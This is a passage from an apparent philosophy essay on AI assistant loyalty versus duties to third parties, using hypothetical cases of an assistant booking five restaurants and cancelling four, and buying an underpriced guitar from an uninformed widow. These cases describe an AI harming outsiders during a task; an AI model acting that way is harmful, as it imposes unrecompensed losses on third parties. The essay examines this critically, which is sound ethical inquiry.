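Suppose a loyal assistant books tables at five restaurants for Saturday night so that its user can choose at the last minute, then cancels four of them at seven o'clock. The user gains a little convenience, while the four restaurants lose $80 each, or $320 in total. None of them will sue over $80, and they may not know that an assistant made the booking.

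The argument from missing remedies applies to the restaurants with almost no changes. The assistant has power over their business and they can't effectively demand redress, so its provider should build in some concern for them. The incentive version is even stronger for the restaurants than for the user. A user who dislikes an assistant can cancel the subscription, which gives the provider a reason to treat users well even if they never sue. The restaurants aren't the provider's customers and can do little more than demand deposits. Kolt also argues that it may be a mistake to focus only on whether an agent serves its user.

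So if a missing remedy is a reason for loyalty to users, it looks like an equally good reason for impartiality towards everyone else. A defender of loyalty could reply that the restaurants need much less than impartiality. They need the assistant not to make bookings it expects to cancel, but it can still give its user's enjoyment more weight than their profits when it decides where to book. Both developers' documents allow for such limits, and a loyal human agent would accept them too.

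The reply also applies to the family without mosquito nets. The assistant took nothing from them and didn't deceive them. They have no remedy against it, but neither does anyone else it could have helped and didn't. If lacking a remedy were enough to give someone a claim, billions of people would have claims against every assistant.

But the same reply also limits the argument when it is made for users. The argument works for the restaurants because misleading them was already wrong, and it works for the user because the money was theirs and the assistant had a job to do. In both cases, the missing remedy is a reason to find another way to protect people from a wrong already identified, but it can't show that something was wrong in the first place.

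Some cases remain hard. Suppose a widow advertises her late husband's guitar for $200, not knowing it's worth $3,000. An assistant that searches thousands of listings finds it and buys it for its user without telling her its value. The law generally lets a buyer stay silent, so she has no remedy. Whether the assistant should have told her depends on what buyers owe sellers who don't know what their goods are worth.
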